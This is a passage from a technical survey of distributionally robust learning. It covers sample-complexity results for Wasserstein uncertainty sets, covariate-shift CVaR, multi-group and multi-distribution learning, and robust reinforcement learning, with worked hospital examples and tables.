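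The reason is geometric. A sample has only n points, and turning P into the sample means moving all of P's probability to those points. Suppose P is uniform on a cube with sides of length 1, and let v_m be the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius 1. Balls of radius r around the n points cover at most a share n·v_m·r^m of the cube. The average distance to the nearest sample point is therefore at least

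(m/(m + 1)) (n·v_m)^(-1/m).

This holds for every possible placement of the points, so no sample can be lucky enough to beat it.

| Dimension m | Data needed to halve the radius | Smallest possible radius, n = 1,000 | Smallest possible radius, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times as much | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 1,024 times as much | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 20 | about 1 million times as much | 0.81 | 0.57 |

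At p = 1, halving the radius takes 2^m times as much data. Kuhn and colleagues give the factor as 2^(m/p) for general p, but for p above 1 that is the factor for halving the p-th power of the distance, not the distance itself. The type-p distance is never smaller than the type-1 distance, so it cannot shrink faster than n^(-1/m) either.

Such a radius makes the guarantee very weak. If the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the worst-case risk can exceed the average loss on the sample by as much as the radius. With 20 dimensions and a million cases, the radius is at least 0.57, so the guarantee is of little use for a loss between 0 and 1.

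### Why the set need not contain the true distribution

By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the type-1 distance between two distributions equals the largest difference between their averages of any function with slope at most 1. A set that contains P must therefore be large enough to cover the sampling error of all such functions at once. One such function is the distance from a point to the nearest sample point, which averages 0 on the sample but at least 0.57 under P in the example with 20 dimensions and a million cases.

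That function depends on the sample, and few learners' candidate losses include anything like it. For a loss fixed in advance, the sampling error is of order n^(-1/2) in any dimension. The worst-case risk on the sample only has to exceed the true average risk for the models in the learner's own class. Kuhn and colleagues therefore describe it as sufficient but not necessary for the ball to contain P. They cite a result for p = 1 in which a radius of order √(log m / n) is enough if the data have a density and the losses depend smoothly on a set of parameters.

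### Linear models and the norm penalty

A Wasserstein set has a simple effect on linear models. Suppose a model predicts from the score θ·x, and its loss is convex in the score and changes by at most G per unit of score. The hinge, logistic and absolute losses all have G = 1. Suppose also that the set has p = 1 and allows changes to inputs but not labels, and that inputs can take any value.

Moving an input from x to x′ changes the score by at most ‖θ‖_* times the distance moved, where ‖θ‖_* is the dual norm of θ, which is its length when distance is Euclidean. Since the average distance moved is at most ρ, the average loss rises by at most ρG‖θ‖_*.

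Some distributions in the set come arbitrarily close to this limit. Take a small share s of the cases and move each one a distance ρ/s in the direction in which its loss eventually rises fastest. The average distance moved is still ρ. As s goes to zero, the moves become so long that nearly all of each move lies where the loss has its steepest slope, and the average loss rises by almost ρG‖θ‖_*. Hence

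worst-case risk = average risk + ρG‖θ‖_*.

With hinge loss, θ = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.1, the added term is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

This term does not depend on the data, so replacing P by the sample changes only the average risk. The error in the worst-case risk is therefore exactly the error in the average risk, whatever the radius and the dimension. Robust learning is then ERM with a known penalty on the size of θ, whereas the variance penalty from shrinking f-divergence sets has to be estimated. A rare loss also adds no more to the worst-case risk than to the average risk. A loss of 1 that occurs once in a million cases adds one millionth, compared with 0.0083 in the earlier example with k = 3/2.

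If inputs must stay within a bounded region, the identity becomes only an upper bound, because cases cannot move arbitrarily far. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, determine which losses of linear models have an exact identity of this kind for each p. They also prove guarantees with a radius of order n^(-1/2) for linear models at every p, including when the goal is to control a CVaR instead of an average.

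The identity also gives the exact radius that protects a linear model. Suppose the loss is θ·x, and let μ be the true mean of the inputs and x̄ their sample mean. The worst-case risk on the sample is then θ·x̄ + ρ‖θ‖, and the true average risk is θ·μ. The worst-case risk is at least the true risk for every θ exactly when ρ is at least the distance between μ and x̄. For 20 independent inputs uniform between 0 and 1, this distance is typically √(20/(12n)), or 0.0013 for a million cases. A set that contains P needs a radius more than 400 times as large. The smaller radius grows only as the square root of the dimension, and it halves when the sample size quadruples.

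### Guarantees for other models

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extends this to general losses for p between 1 and 2. With a radius of order n^(-1/2), up to logarithms, the true average risk of every model in the class is, with high probability, at most

worst-case risk on the sample + a term of order 1/n.

Gao shows that the sampling error in a model's average loss is limited by how much the loss varies as the data points move. This variation is the steepest slope of the loss at p = 1 and its root-mean-square gradient at p = 2. The robust term is approximately the radius times this variation, so it is large for the models whose sampling error may be large. The result requires conditions on the data distribution that keep sample averages close to their means. In Gao's examples, which include portfolio choice, linear prediction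 and neural networks, the constants depend only mildly on the dimension.

Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, remove the remaining 1/n term. Their guarantee is exact and covers losses with kinks, such as those of neural networks with ReLU activations. They assume the data lie in a compact space and the losses are continuous and form a class of limited richness. They also exclude models whose loss is the same on every case. The sample must be large enough that the radius the guarantee requires stays well below a critical value, beyond which some model's worst-case risk equals its maximum loss.

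Their radius limits the average transport cost itself, without the p-th root. If the cost is the squared distance (p = 2), a radius of n^(-1/2) allows an average movement of order n^(-1/4). Their bound on how far the worst-case risk can exceed the true average risk is then also of order n^(-1/4), compared with n^(-1/2) at p = 1. Neither exponent depends on the dimension.

Gao's guarantees and those of Le and Malick mainly serve a learner whose set shrinks and who wants a low average risk. For a fixed radius, where the target is the worst-case risk itself, Lee and Raginsky use the dual formula

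worst-case risk = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ^p + E_P[ sup over z′ of (loss(z′) − λ·distance(z, z′)^p) ] }.

The number λ sets the penalty for moving a case. Each case z contributes the highest value of loss minus penalty that it can reach. For a fixed λ, the expression is an ordinary average of bounded quantities, without the root after averaging that made rare losses so harmful for f-divergence sets with k below 2.

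Suppose the space of cases has diameter D, the losses lie between 0 and M, and each loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. Only prices up to L/ρ^(p−1) then matter. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust learner's excess worst-case risk is at most

48C/√n + 48LD^p/(ρ^(p−1)√n) + 3M√(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where C measures the richness of the class through its covering numbers. At p = 1 the radius drops out entirely. At p = 2 the middle term grows as the radius shrinks, which is an artefact of the proof, as it was for f-divergence sets. Lee and Raginsky bound ERM's excess worst-case risk by its excess average risk plus Lρ, and the second part does not vanish with more data.

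The dimension can still enter through C. For squared loss with a one-unit neural network, Lee and Raginsky obtain a constant that grows as the square root of the dimension. For a Gaussian kernel class, their constant contains the factor

(32 + 2560·m·r²/σ²)^((m+1)/2),

where r is the radius of the region of inputs and σ the width of the kernel. With m = 10 and r = σ, this is about 10^24. The exponent of n is still −1/2, but the bound is useless at any realistic sample size. The factor describes how rich the class is, so the corresponding bound for ERM contains it too.

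The slow n^(-1/m) rate also returns when the size of a real shift has to be estimated from data. Lee and Raginsky consider choosing the radius this way, using unlabelled samples of the old and new populations. Suppose two hospitals have identical patient populations, with each patient described by 20 independent measurements that are uniform between 0 and 1. By the same geometric argument, samples of a million patients from each hospital would still be at least 0.57 apart on average. A learner who set the radius to this distance would guard against a shift that does not exist.

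### Changes in the inputs alone

A new hospital may have a different mix of patients while a patient with given scan features has the same chance of illness as before. The distribution of the inputs X changes, but the distribution of the outcome Y given X does not. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, study the worst-case risk over all subpopulations that differ from the whole only in their inputs and make up at least a share α of it. They show that this risk equals

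inf over η of { E[(E[loss | X] − η)_+]/α + η }.

This is the CVaR formula with each loss replaced by the conditional mean loss, the average loss over all cases with the same inputs.

Suppose the scan program errs on 10% of patients and α is 0.1. If the errors are independent of the scan, every group of patients selected by their inputs has a 10% error rate, so the new worst-case risk is 0.1. Ordinary CVaR equals 1 because it averages the loss over only the misread patients. It is never below the new risk, so it is a safe substitute that converges at n^(-1/2), but it can be far too pessimistic.

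Ordinary CVaR can also select the wrong model. In an example by Duchi and colleagues, a model predicts an outcome as θx. The outcome is |x| for the 15% of cases with negative x, and |x| plus normal noise for the rest. ERM chooses θ = 1, which has an average loss of 1 on the minority and 0.80 on the majority. Ordinary CVaR concentrates on noisy cases from the majority, whereas the conditional mean loss averages out the noise, so a learner that uses it can identify the minority as the group the model serves badly.

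### When each input appears once

The difficulty lies in estimating the conditional mean loss. If several people can label the same scan, the learner can average the losses for each scan. With n scans and r labels for each, Duchi and colleagues bound the error for one model by a constant times

(M/α) √((1 + log(1/δ))/min(n, r)),

whatever the dimension of the inputs. This guarantee needs many labels. To reach an error ε, both n and r must be of order 1/ε², so the total number of labels is of order 1/ε⁴.

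Most data contain one outcome for each input. Using that single loss in place of the conditional mean gives ordinary CVaR again. More data does not remove the difference between this and the CVaR of the conditional mean, and without further assumptions no other method can remove it either. Suppose a program errs on half of all patients. It might err on each patient with probability 0.5, or it might always err on certain kinds of scans and never on the rest, where these kinds form an arbitrary pattern that covers half the patients. If no two patients have the same scan, samples from the two cases look alike, but the worst-case risk at α = 0.5 is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

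A learner that has to choose a model fails on the same pair of worlds. Suppose a second program errs at random on 75% of patients, so its worst-case risk is 0.75 in both worlds. The first program's worst-case risk is 0.25 lower than that in the first world and 0.25 higher in the second, and the learner cannot tell from the sample which world it is in.

### What smoothness buys

Duchi and colleagues assume that the conditional mean loss changes at a bounded rate with the inputs, so that similar patients provide information about each other. Their method uses the identity

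E[(E[loss | X] − η)_+] = sup over h of E[h(X)(loss − η)],

where h takes values between 0 and 1 and selects a group by its inputs. If h can be any function and each input appears once, h can select exactly the cases with losses above η, which gives ordinary CVaR. The method therefore limits how quickly h can change. Such a function cannot select one patient without also selecting patients with similar scans, and averaging over them reduces the noise. With no limit on h the method becomes ordinary CVaR, and if h cannot change at all it becomes ERM.

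For technical reasons they minimise an upper bound on the worst-case risk, which replaces the average excess loss by its k*-norm, with k* between 1 and 2. The guaranteed excess over the best value of this bound is of order

n^(-(k* − 1)/(m + 1)),

where m is the number of inputs. The theorem assumes bounded losses and a bounded space of cases. It also contains a tuning constant ε, which adds an error of up to ε^(k−1)/α, and reducing ε increases the constant in front of the rate.

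| Number of inputs | Data needed to halve the error, k* = 2 | Data needed to halve the error, k* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times as much | 64 times as much |
| 5 | 64 times as much | 4,096 times as much |
| 10 | 2,048 times as much | about 4 million times as much |
| 20 | about 2 million times as much | about 4 trillion times as much |

Ordinary CVaR needs 4 times as much data in every row. A smaller k* brings the upper bound closer to the worst-case risk but makes it harder to estimate.

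### Why the dimension penalty remains

These figures come from an upper bound, but Duchi and colleagues also prove that an unfavourable dependence on the dimension is unavoidable without further assumptions about the form of the conditional mean loss.

The argument with two worlds shows why smoothness cannot remove the dependence on dimension. Splitting the range of each of 20 inputs in half gives about a million cells, and a smooth conditional mean loss can still be somewhat higher in some cells than in others. If 500 cases are spread evenly over the inputs, they all land in different cells with probability 0.89. The learner then has at most one case from each cell, so it cannot tell a difference between cells from random noise.

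Dividing each range into quarters gives about a trillion cells, and about 500,000 cases then have the same probability as before of all landing in different cells. Smoothness now allows differences between cells only half as large. Halving the undetectable error therefore takes at least about 1,000 times as much data with 20 inputs, and at least 2^(m/2) times as much with m inputs. The upper bound at k* = 2 gives a factor of about 2 million. The exact factor lies between these figures, but both grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

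Particular problems can be much easier. The simulations in the first version of *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* extend the regression example to 10 and 50 inputs and measure the loss on the worst 5% of the population. With 1 to 10 inputs, the method was substantially better than both ERM and ordinary CVaR with about 500 cases or more. With 50 inputs, it converged more slowly but still outperformed both with more than 1,000 cases.

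Two features of this experiment favour the method. Only one input variable affects the outcome, and the researchers chose the smoothness limit using 1,000 held-out data points with 100 labels each, which real data rarely provide. Duchi and colleagues suggest another explanation. Their estimate can fall below the bound it approximates by at most order n^(-1/4), whatever the number of input variables. The slow rate applies only to how far the estimate can lie above the bound. With many input variables, the method may therefore be too cautious more often than too optimistic.

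The penalties for Wasserstein sets and for input shifts both arise because sample points in many dimensions lie far apart. For Wasserstein sets, the slow rate came from covering every function of bounded slope, although the learner only had to cover the losses of its own models. A linear class is small enough for an n^(-1/2) rate, and only a class nearly as rich as all functions of bounded slope would have the slow rate. For input shifts, the large collection of functions is part of the risk itself, because the learner must protect every group that the inputs can define. Choosing a simpler model does not shrink that collection, but assuming a simpler form for the conditional mean loss would shrink it. Duchi and colleagues leave open which assumptions are both realistic and strong enough to give a faster rate.

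## What does it cost to do well on every one of several known groups?

CVaR guards against subpopulations that nobody has identified, but often the learner knows which groups matter. A company might want one program for reading scans that works well at each of 20 hospitals. The uncertainty set then contains only 20 distributions, and the company can collect labelled scans from any of them.

Researchers call this problem multi-distribution learning. Group DRO, collaborative learning and agnostic federated learning are close variants of it.

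### One predictor for k groups

Let k be the number of groups, each with its own distribution, and take a class of classifiers with VC dimension d. A classifier's worst-group error is its highest error rate in any group, and OPT is the lowest worst-group error in the class. The learner must return a predictor whose error rate is at most OPT + ε in every group. If OPT is 10% and ε is one percentage point, the scan program may err on at most 11% of patients at each hospital. The sample complexity is the total number of cases needed across all groups.

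With a single group, this is ordinary learning, which takes on the order of d/ε² cases, or 10 million for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. This count and those below omit constants and, unless stated otherwise, logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparison.

### Fixed samples and sampling on demand

A learner that collects all its data in advance needs on the order of dk/ε² cases, about as many as it would need to learn each group separately. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, describe this number as unavoidable for such a learner. For the 20 hospitals, it comes to 200 million cases.

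A learner that chooses where to sample next based on the data so far can avoid most of this extra sampling. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) explain why, using a noise-free problem in which some groups need far more data than others. Suppose there are 100 groups. One needs about d cases, ten need about d/10 each, and the other 89 need about d/100 each. The learner does not know which group is which, and until it has about d/10 cases from a group, it cannot tell whether that group needs d/10 or d.

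| Rounds of sampling | Strategy | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d from every group | 100d |
| 2 | d/10 from every group, then d from the one unfinished group | 11d |
| 3 | d/100 from every group, d/10 from the 11 unfinished groups, then d from the last one | 3.1d |

Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao prove that this pattern holds generally for problems with a perfect classifier. With r rounds of sampling, the learner can reduce the factor multiplying d from k to about k^(2/r), and no learner can reduce it below about k^(1/r). Around log k rounds therefore remove nearly all of the need for extra samples.

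Without a perfect classifier, the best possible sample complexity is

(d + k)/ε²

up to logarithmic factors, which is 10.2 million for the 20 hospitals. Robustness to 20 groups then adds only 2% to the cost of learning one group. The lower bound came first, and several papers were needed to match it.

### A game between a learner and a group-chooser

The methods that reach this sample complexity treat learning as a repeated game. In each round, a group-chooser assigns weights to the groups, and the learner finds a model with nearly the lowest error on the weighted mixture. The group-chooser then estimates the model's error in each group and multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × error), where η is a small step size. This update, known as Hedge, makes groups with high error count for more in the next round. After T rounds, the learner returns a randomised predictor, which picks one of the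 T models at random for each new case.

Some classifier in the class has an error of at most OPT in every group, and so on every mixture of groups. The learner's model in each round therefore has an error of at most OPT, plus a small learning error, on that round's mixture. Hedge guarantees that the average of these mixture errors over the T rounds is below the models' average error in any single group by at most a term of order √(log k/T). The randomised predictor's error rate in each group equals the average error of the T models in that group, so it is at most OPT plus the learning error plus a term of order √(log k/T).

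To make the last term as small as ε, the game needs about log k/ε² rounds, or 30,000 for the 20 hospitals. If the learner draws d/ε² new cases in every round, the total is of order d/ε⁴, or 100 billion cases, which is 500 times as many as using fixed samples would require.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, showed how to use much less data per round. The two players need different kinds of data. One case from the current mixture gives the learner a rough estimate of every model's error on that mixture. The group-chooser wants to know one model's error in every group, which takes k cases, but those k cases remain useful for judging other models later. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also let the learner adjust its choice of model gradually, with an update like the group-chooser's, instead of finding the best model anew each round. The estimates then only have to be accurate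 on average over the whole game. For a finite class of N models and a failure probability of δ, their method needs on the order of

(log N + k log(k/δ))/ε²

cases, so the groups add to the cost of learning instead of multiplying it.

A class with a finite VC dimension can contain infinitely many models, in which case the method first builds a finite list that represents them. This takes about d/ε cases from each of the k groups, which adds about dk/ε to the total. For the 20 hospitals, that is 2 million cases, bringing the total to 12.2 million.

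Two papers from December 2023 removed the extra term. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) reduced the number of rounds. If a model's errors in different groups differ by at most B, Hedge needs about B²/ε² rounds. Peng starts from a method that needs (d + k)/ε⁴ cases and runs it inside each round at the coarser accuracy √ε, which takes (d + k)/ε² cases. The resulting model's error is at most OPT + √ε in every group. After discarding models that do badly on any set of groups with at least half the total weight, Peng can treat every error below OPT − √ε as if it were OPT − √ε. This makes B equal to 2√ε, so about 1/ε rounds are enough, and the total falls to (d + k)/ε³. Repeating this step on each improved method lowers the exponent to 8/3, then to 5/2, and eventually as close to 2 as desired.

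*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) keeps all the rounds but reuses the data. Its learner keeps one growing pool of cases and adds to it only when some group's weight has roughly doubled since the last addition. The number of cases from each group stays proportional to the highest weight that group has reached, so the total is about (d + k)/ε² times the sum of these highest weights.

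That sum could be as large as k if every group had a weight near 1 at some point. Zhang and colleagues prove that it grows only as a power of a logarithm. The weights add up to 1, so at most eight groups can have a weight of 1/8 or more at the same time. A group's weight usually needs about 1/ε² rounds to grow from 1/8 to 1/4, and the game lasts only about (log k)/ε² rounds, so only about log k groups can reach a weight of 1/4. A similar but longer argument covers groups with smaller weights.

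The proof of this result bounds the sum of highest weights by a constant times the eighth power of log(k/(δε)), and that power is about 160 million for k = 20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The sum of 20 weights cannot exceed 20, so at this size the theorem guarantees no saving over fixed samples. The older bound of Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao has smaller logarithmic factors, which Awasthi and colleagues write out. With those factors included, the older bound is about 54 million cases for the 20 hospitals, still well below 200 million.

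Tens of thousands of rounds are also impractical if each one means asking hospitals for more scans. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao reduced the number to about √k, up to logarithms, with the same sample complexity. They also prove that the number of rounds must grow as some power of k within the optimisation framework behind their method, so using far fewer rounds would require a different kind of method.

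### Why the answer has to mix models

The low sample complexity depends on letting the learner return a mixture of models. Suppose that for each of the 20 hospitals there are a million classifiers whose error rate is 2 percentage points above the best attainable at that hospital and equal to the best attainable at the other 19. One further classifier matches the best error rate everywhere. A predictor that picks a classifier at random for each patient will pick one that does worse at that patient's hospital only one time in 20. Its error rate is therefore only 0.1 points above the best attainable at every hospital, and finding it takes no data.

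A learner that must return a single classifier from the class has to find the one that does well at every hospital. At each hospital, it needs enough scans to rule out a million classifiers that do badly there, and scans from the other hospitals do not help. The total number of scans it needs is therefore the number for one hospital multiplied by the number of hospitals.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for some classes of at most 2^d models, any method that returns one model from the class needs at least on the order of dk/ε² cases, even if it chooses which groups to sample. In this setting, on-demand sampling saves at most constant and logarithmic factors over fixed samples.

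A majority vote of the T models is deterministic, but it may not belong to the class, and its guarantee is weaker. The vote is wrong only when at least half of the models are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice their average error rate. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao therefore obtain an error bound of 2·OPT + ε for a deterministic classifier, compared with OPT + ε for a randomised one. If OPT is 10% and ε is 1%, the bounds are 21% and 11%. If OPT is zero, the vote's guarantee is almost as good as the randomised classifier's.

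*Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) shows that turning the randomised predictor into an equally good deterministic one is computationally hard in general, but easy under an additional condition on the distributions.

The problem does not arise when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, because averaging the T parameter values gives a single model whose loss is no higher than the average of the T losses. For this case, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao give a sample complexity of order (D + k log(k/δ))/ε², where D measures the size of the parameter space.

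### When some classifier is perfect in every group

If one classifier in the class makes no errors in any group, the number of cases needed falls to about (d + k)/ε. For the 20 hospitals this is 102,000 cases, compared with 100,000 for one hospital. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018) prove in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* that a factor of order log k over the number needed for one group is enough, and that this factor is unavoidable when k is at most polynomial in d.

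One simple method repeatedly halves the list of groups. The learner trains a classifier on an equal mixture of all the groups. If its average excess error over the groups is at most ε/2, then its excess can be ε or more in at most half of them. The learner tests the classifier on new cases from each group, keeps it for the groups that pass, and repeats with the others. With twenty hospitals, this takes at most five rounds. It produces a separate classifier for each set of groups, but majority votes can turn such results into one predictor.

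The tests need few cases because a good classifier is known to make almost no errors. About 1/ε cases from a group are enough to tell an error rate near zero from one of ε.

### The cost of certifying a noisy classifier

Real labels contain mistakes, but usually not arbitrary ones. Bounded label noise assumes that one classifier f* in the class is best in every group, and that each input's label differs from f*'s prediction with probability at most η < 1/2. The Bernstein condition then holds, so ERM needs only about d/ε cases for a single group.

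One might expect a cost of (d + k)/ε for k groups. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that it is higher. With a noise rate of 1/4, every method needs at least on the order of

d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε)

cases, even if it may choose where to sample and return a different classifier for each group. Their version of the halving method reaches this bound up to logarithms.

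The learner needs the extra samples for the tests. Suppose the best attainable error rate at a hospital is 25%, and the learner must determine whether a candidate classifier's error rate is 25% or 26%. With 10,000 scans, the measured error rate has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points, so the test needs roughly that many. In general, detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² scans.

Learning a good classifier takes fewer cases because it only requires comparing classifiers. A classifier whose error rate is one percentage point above that of f* disagrees with f* on 2% of cases. Among 1,000 scans there are about 20 disagreements, and f* matches the label on about 15 of them. The noise on the other 980 scans affects both classifiers equally, so it cancels out. But this comparison needs a good reference classifier, and finding one takes about d/ε cases. The test that needs fewer cases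 therefore takes min(1/ε², d/ε) cases for each group.

Hanashiro and colleagues show that no test can do better. In a small version of their construction, with d = 10 and ε = 0.01, 80% of the scans at one hospital are of one common kind, and the rest are spread evenly over 100 rare kinds. The best classifier either never refers anyone or refers only patients whose scans are of ten randomly chosen rare kinds. Never referring has an error rate of 25% in the first case and 26% in the second.

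A tester can look for the extra point in the overall share of "refer" labels, which takes on the order of 10,000 scans. It can also look for rare kinds that repeatedly get "refer" labels. This takes on the order of d/ε, or 1,000 scans, in which each rare kind appears about twice.

If each of the k hospitals has its own kinds of scan, and at most one hospital has the ten hidden kinds, the VC dimension of the class is still 10 for any k, because no classifier in it refers patients at more than one hospital. Scans from one hospital carry no information about scan kinds at another, so the tester has to examine every hospital separately. Testing therefore needs k times as many scans, but learning does not.

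The last step turns the lower bound on testing into one on learning. Any method that learns a nearly best classifier for every hospital also gives a test, which compares the classifier it returns for each hospital with "never refer". The comparison needs only about 1/ε more scans per hospital. If the learning method used much less data than testing requires, this test would need less data than the lower bound allows.

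The next table compares the three assumptions about the labels, for d = 1,000, k = 20 and ε = 0.01.

| Labels | One group | 20 groups, fixed samples | 20 groups, on-demand sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 10,000,000 | 200,000,000 | 10,200,000 |
| Some classifier is perfect in every group | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 102,000 |
| Bounded noise at rate 1/4 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 300,000 |

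Bounded noise makes the task much easier than it is with no assumption, but robustness then requires a larger relative increase in samples. Twenty groups require three times as many samples as one, compared with 1.02 times in the other two rows. The factor depends on the target error.

| Target ε | One group | 20 groups, bounded noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 |
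| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 21,000,000 | 21 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 210,000,000 | 21 |

When ε is between about 1/d = 0.001 and k/d = 0.02, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε² for 20 groups and as 1/ε for one group, so robustness slows the rate of convergence. Below 1/d, learning each group separately takes as few samples as any other method, and the number needed grows as 1/ε for both 20 groups and one group. Robustness then multiplies the number of samples by a constant factor of about k.

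Hanashiro and colleagues prove the lower bound only when d and 1/ε are both at least 40 million, so the tables illustrate the formula outside the range of the theorem. The upper bound has no such restriction, and it shows that testing needs fewer cases when there is less noise. Its testing term is k(ε + η*)/ε², where η* is the best classifier's error rate in the noisiest group. At ε = 0.01 this is 52,000 cases when η* is 25% and 4,000 when η* is 1%. It is an open question whether the lower bound falls with the noise in the same way.

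These results let the learner aim for the best attainable error in the noisiest group, or for a noise rate that it knows in advance. Minimax regret is a stricter aim, requiring the learner to come within ε of the best attainable error in each group. If nobody knows those errors and the noise may vary from input to input, the lower bound gains a further term of order k√d/ε. The learner then cannot judge a classifier by its overall error rate, because a high rate can come from noisy labels as well as from a bad classifier. Distinguishing the two requires seeing the same inputs more than once, and with d rare inputs the first repeats appear only after about √d of them have been drawn. In the hospital example the new term is about 63,000 cases, though the proof again requires a far larger d. Hanashiro and colleagues do not know whether the true sample requirement is as high as kd/ε.

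The lower bound also applies to a learner that must return one shared classifier for all the groups, since a learner allowed a different classifier for each group could still return the same one for all of them. Whether a shared classifier can also reach the upper bound remains open.

### When each group's error still falls as 1/n

In *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (October 2026), Sun, Chzhen and colleagues studied a learner that has one sample of n cases from the whole population and cannot choose which groups to sample from. The groups may overlap, as patients over 65 and patients with diabetes do, and each case's group memberships are known. In every group, the predictor has to do nearly as well as the best model for that group.

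A group g with a share P(g) of the population contributes about n·P(g) cases. If there are F models and G groups, the excess error in group g is at most of order

√(log(FG)/(n·P(g)))

without further assumptions. Sun and colleagues ask when the square root disappears, so that the excess falls as 1/n.

Their condition extends the Bernstein condition to groups. Let Δ be the loss of the learner's prediction minus the loss of the group's best model on the same case. The condition requires that, within the group,

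average of Δ² ≤ γ × average of Δ

for some constant γ. This has to hold for every prediction that the learner might form by mixing models, with weights that depend on which groups the case belongs to. The excess error is then proportional to (γ + 1) log(FG)/(n·P(g)), apart from smaller terms.

| Situation in group g | γ |
|---|---|
| Some model makes no errors in the group | 1 |
| The class contains the best possible classifier for the group, and the probability of label 1 is always at least β away from 1/2 | 1/(2β) |
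| Every other model has an average loss at least δ higher than the best model's, in every part of the group whose members belong to exactly the same groups | 1/δ |

With a noise rate of 1/4, β is 1/4 and γ is 2, so the excess in each group falls as 1/n. Hanashiro and colleagues proved that more cases are needed under the same noise, but the two results are compatible. With 20 equally large groups and log F equal to 1,000, reaching an excess of 0.01 takes about 100,000 cases from each group, or 2 million in total. That is as many as learning each group separately would take, and more than the 300,000 above. Sun and colleagues describe how the error in a group falls with that group's own cases, while the 300,000 depends on how far the groups can share data.

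The method of Sun and colleagues saves data when there are many overlapping groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define up to 1,024 combinations, and a separate model for each combination would have about a thousandth of the data. Sun and colleagues prove that training separate models does badly when there are many groups. Their predictor instead uses an online learning method that treats every pair of a model and a group as an adviser, used only on cases from that group. The guarantee then depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm. The same predictor works whether or not a group satisfies the condition, and groups that do not satisfy it keep the slower n^(-1/2) guarantee.

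The condition is worded strictly because groups can overlap. A model can be clearly best for patients over 65 as a whole and still be worse than another model for those who also have diabetes. Sun and colleagues weaken the condition by requiring the inequality only for single models instead of mixtures, and the gap δ only over whole groups instead of their parts. For some problems that meet both weaker requirements, every learner has, with probability at least 0.28, an excess of at least 1/(14√(n·P(g))) in some group g.

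## Does robustness raise the sample cost of reinforcement learning?

Each learner so far has made a single prediction or decision. In reinforcement learning, a program makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the situation it faces next, so errors in the estimated worst case add up over many steps. Depending on the uncertainty set, learning a robust strategy can take many times more data than learning an ordinary one, or a small fraction as much.

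### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step the program observes a state s, such as the condition of a machine, and takes an action a, such as a speed setting. It receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, and the next state follows a transition distribution that depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value function V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is below 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

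In the robust version, the transition distribution for each state and action can be any Q within a radius σ of the nominal distribution P, which produced the data. A policy's robust value is its lowest value over all these possibilities. The best robust values satisfy

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over Q of E_Q[V(next state)] }.

Most results assume a simulator that can sample a next state for any state and action. The learner draws N samples for each state-action pair, replaces P with the observed frequencies, and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. It succeeds if its policy's robust value is within ε of the best robust value in every state.

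### Sample counts under two distances

With S states and A actions, ordinary reinforcement learning takes on the order of

SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants here and below. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is a million samples per pair, or 200 million for a machine with 50 states and 4 speed settings.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that robustness can move this number in either direction. For total variation they proved matching upper and lower bounds of

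SA/((1 − γ)²ε²) × min(1/(1 − γ), 1/σ),

provided that ε is small enough. This never exceeds the ordinary count. At σ = 0.5 it comes to 20,000 samples per pair, 50 times fewer. For chi-square with σ near 1, the count is SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which is 100 million per pair, or 100 times more. (Their chi-square divergence lacks the factor 1/2, so σ = 1 is the radius of 0.5 used for the scan program.)

Away from σ = 1, their chi-square bounds were far apart. At σ = 10 the bounds put the count between 68,000 and 1.1 billion samples per pair, so robust learning might have needed fewer samples than ordinary learning or many more. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents newer bounds that close most of this gap. They put the robust count between 1 + σ/(1 − γ) and 1 + max(√σ, σ)/(1 − γ) times the ordinary count. The table gives these multiples at γ =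 0.99.

| Radius σ | Total variation | Chi-square, lower bound | Chi-square, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 51 | 72 |
| 1 | – | 101 | 101 |
| 10 | – | 1,001 | 1,001 |

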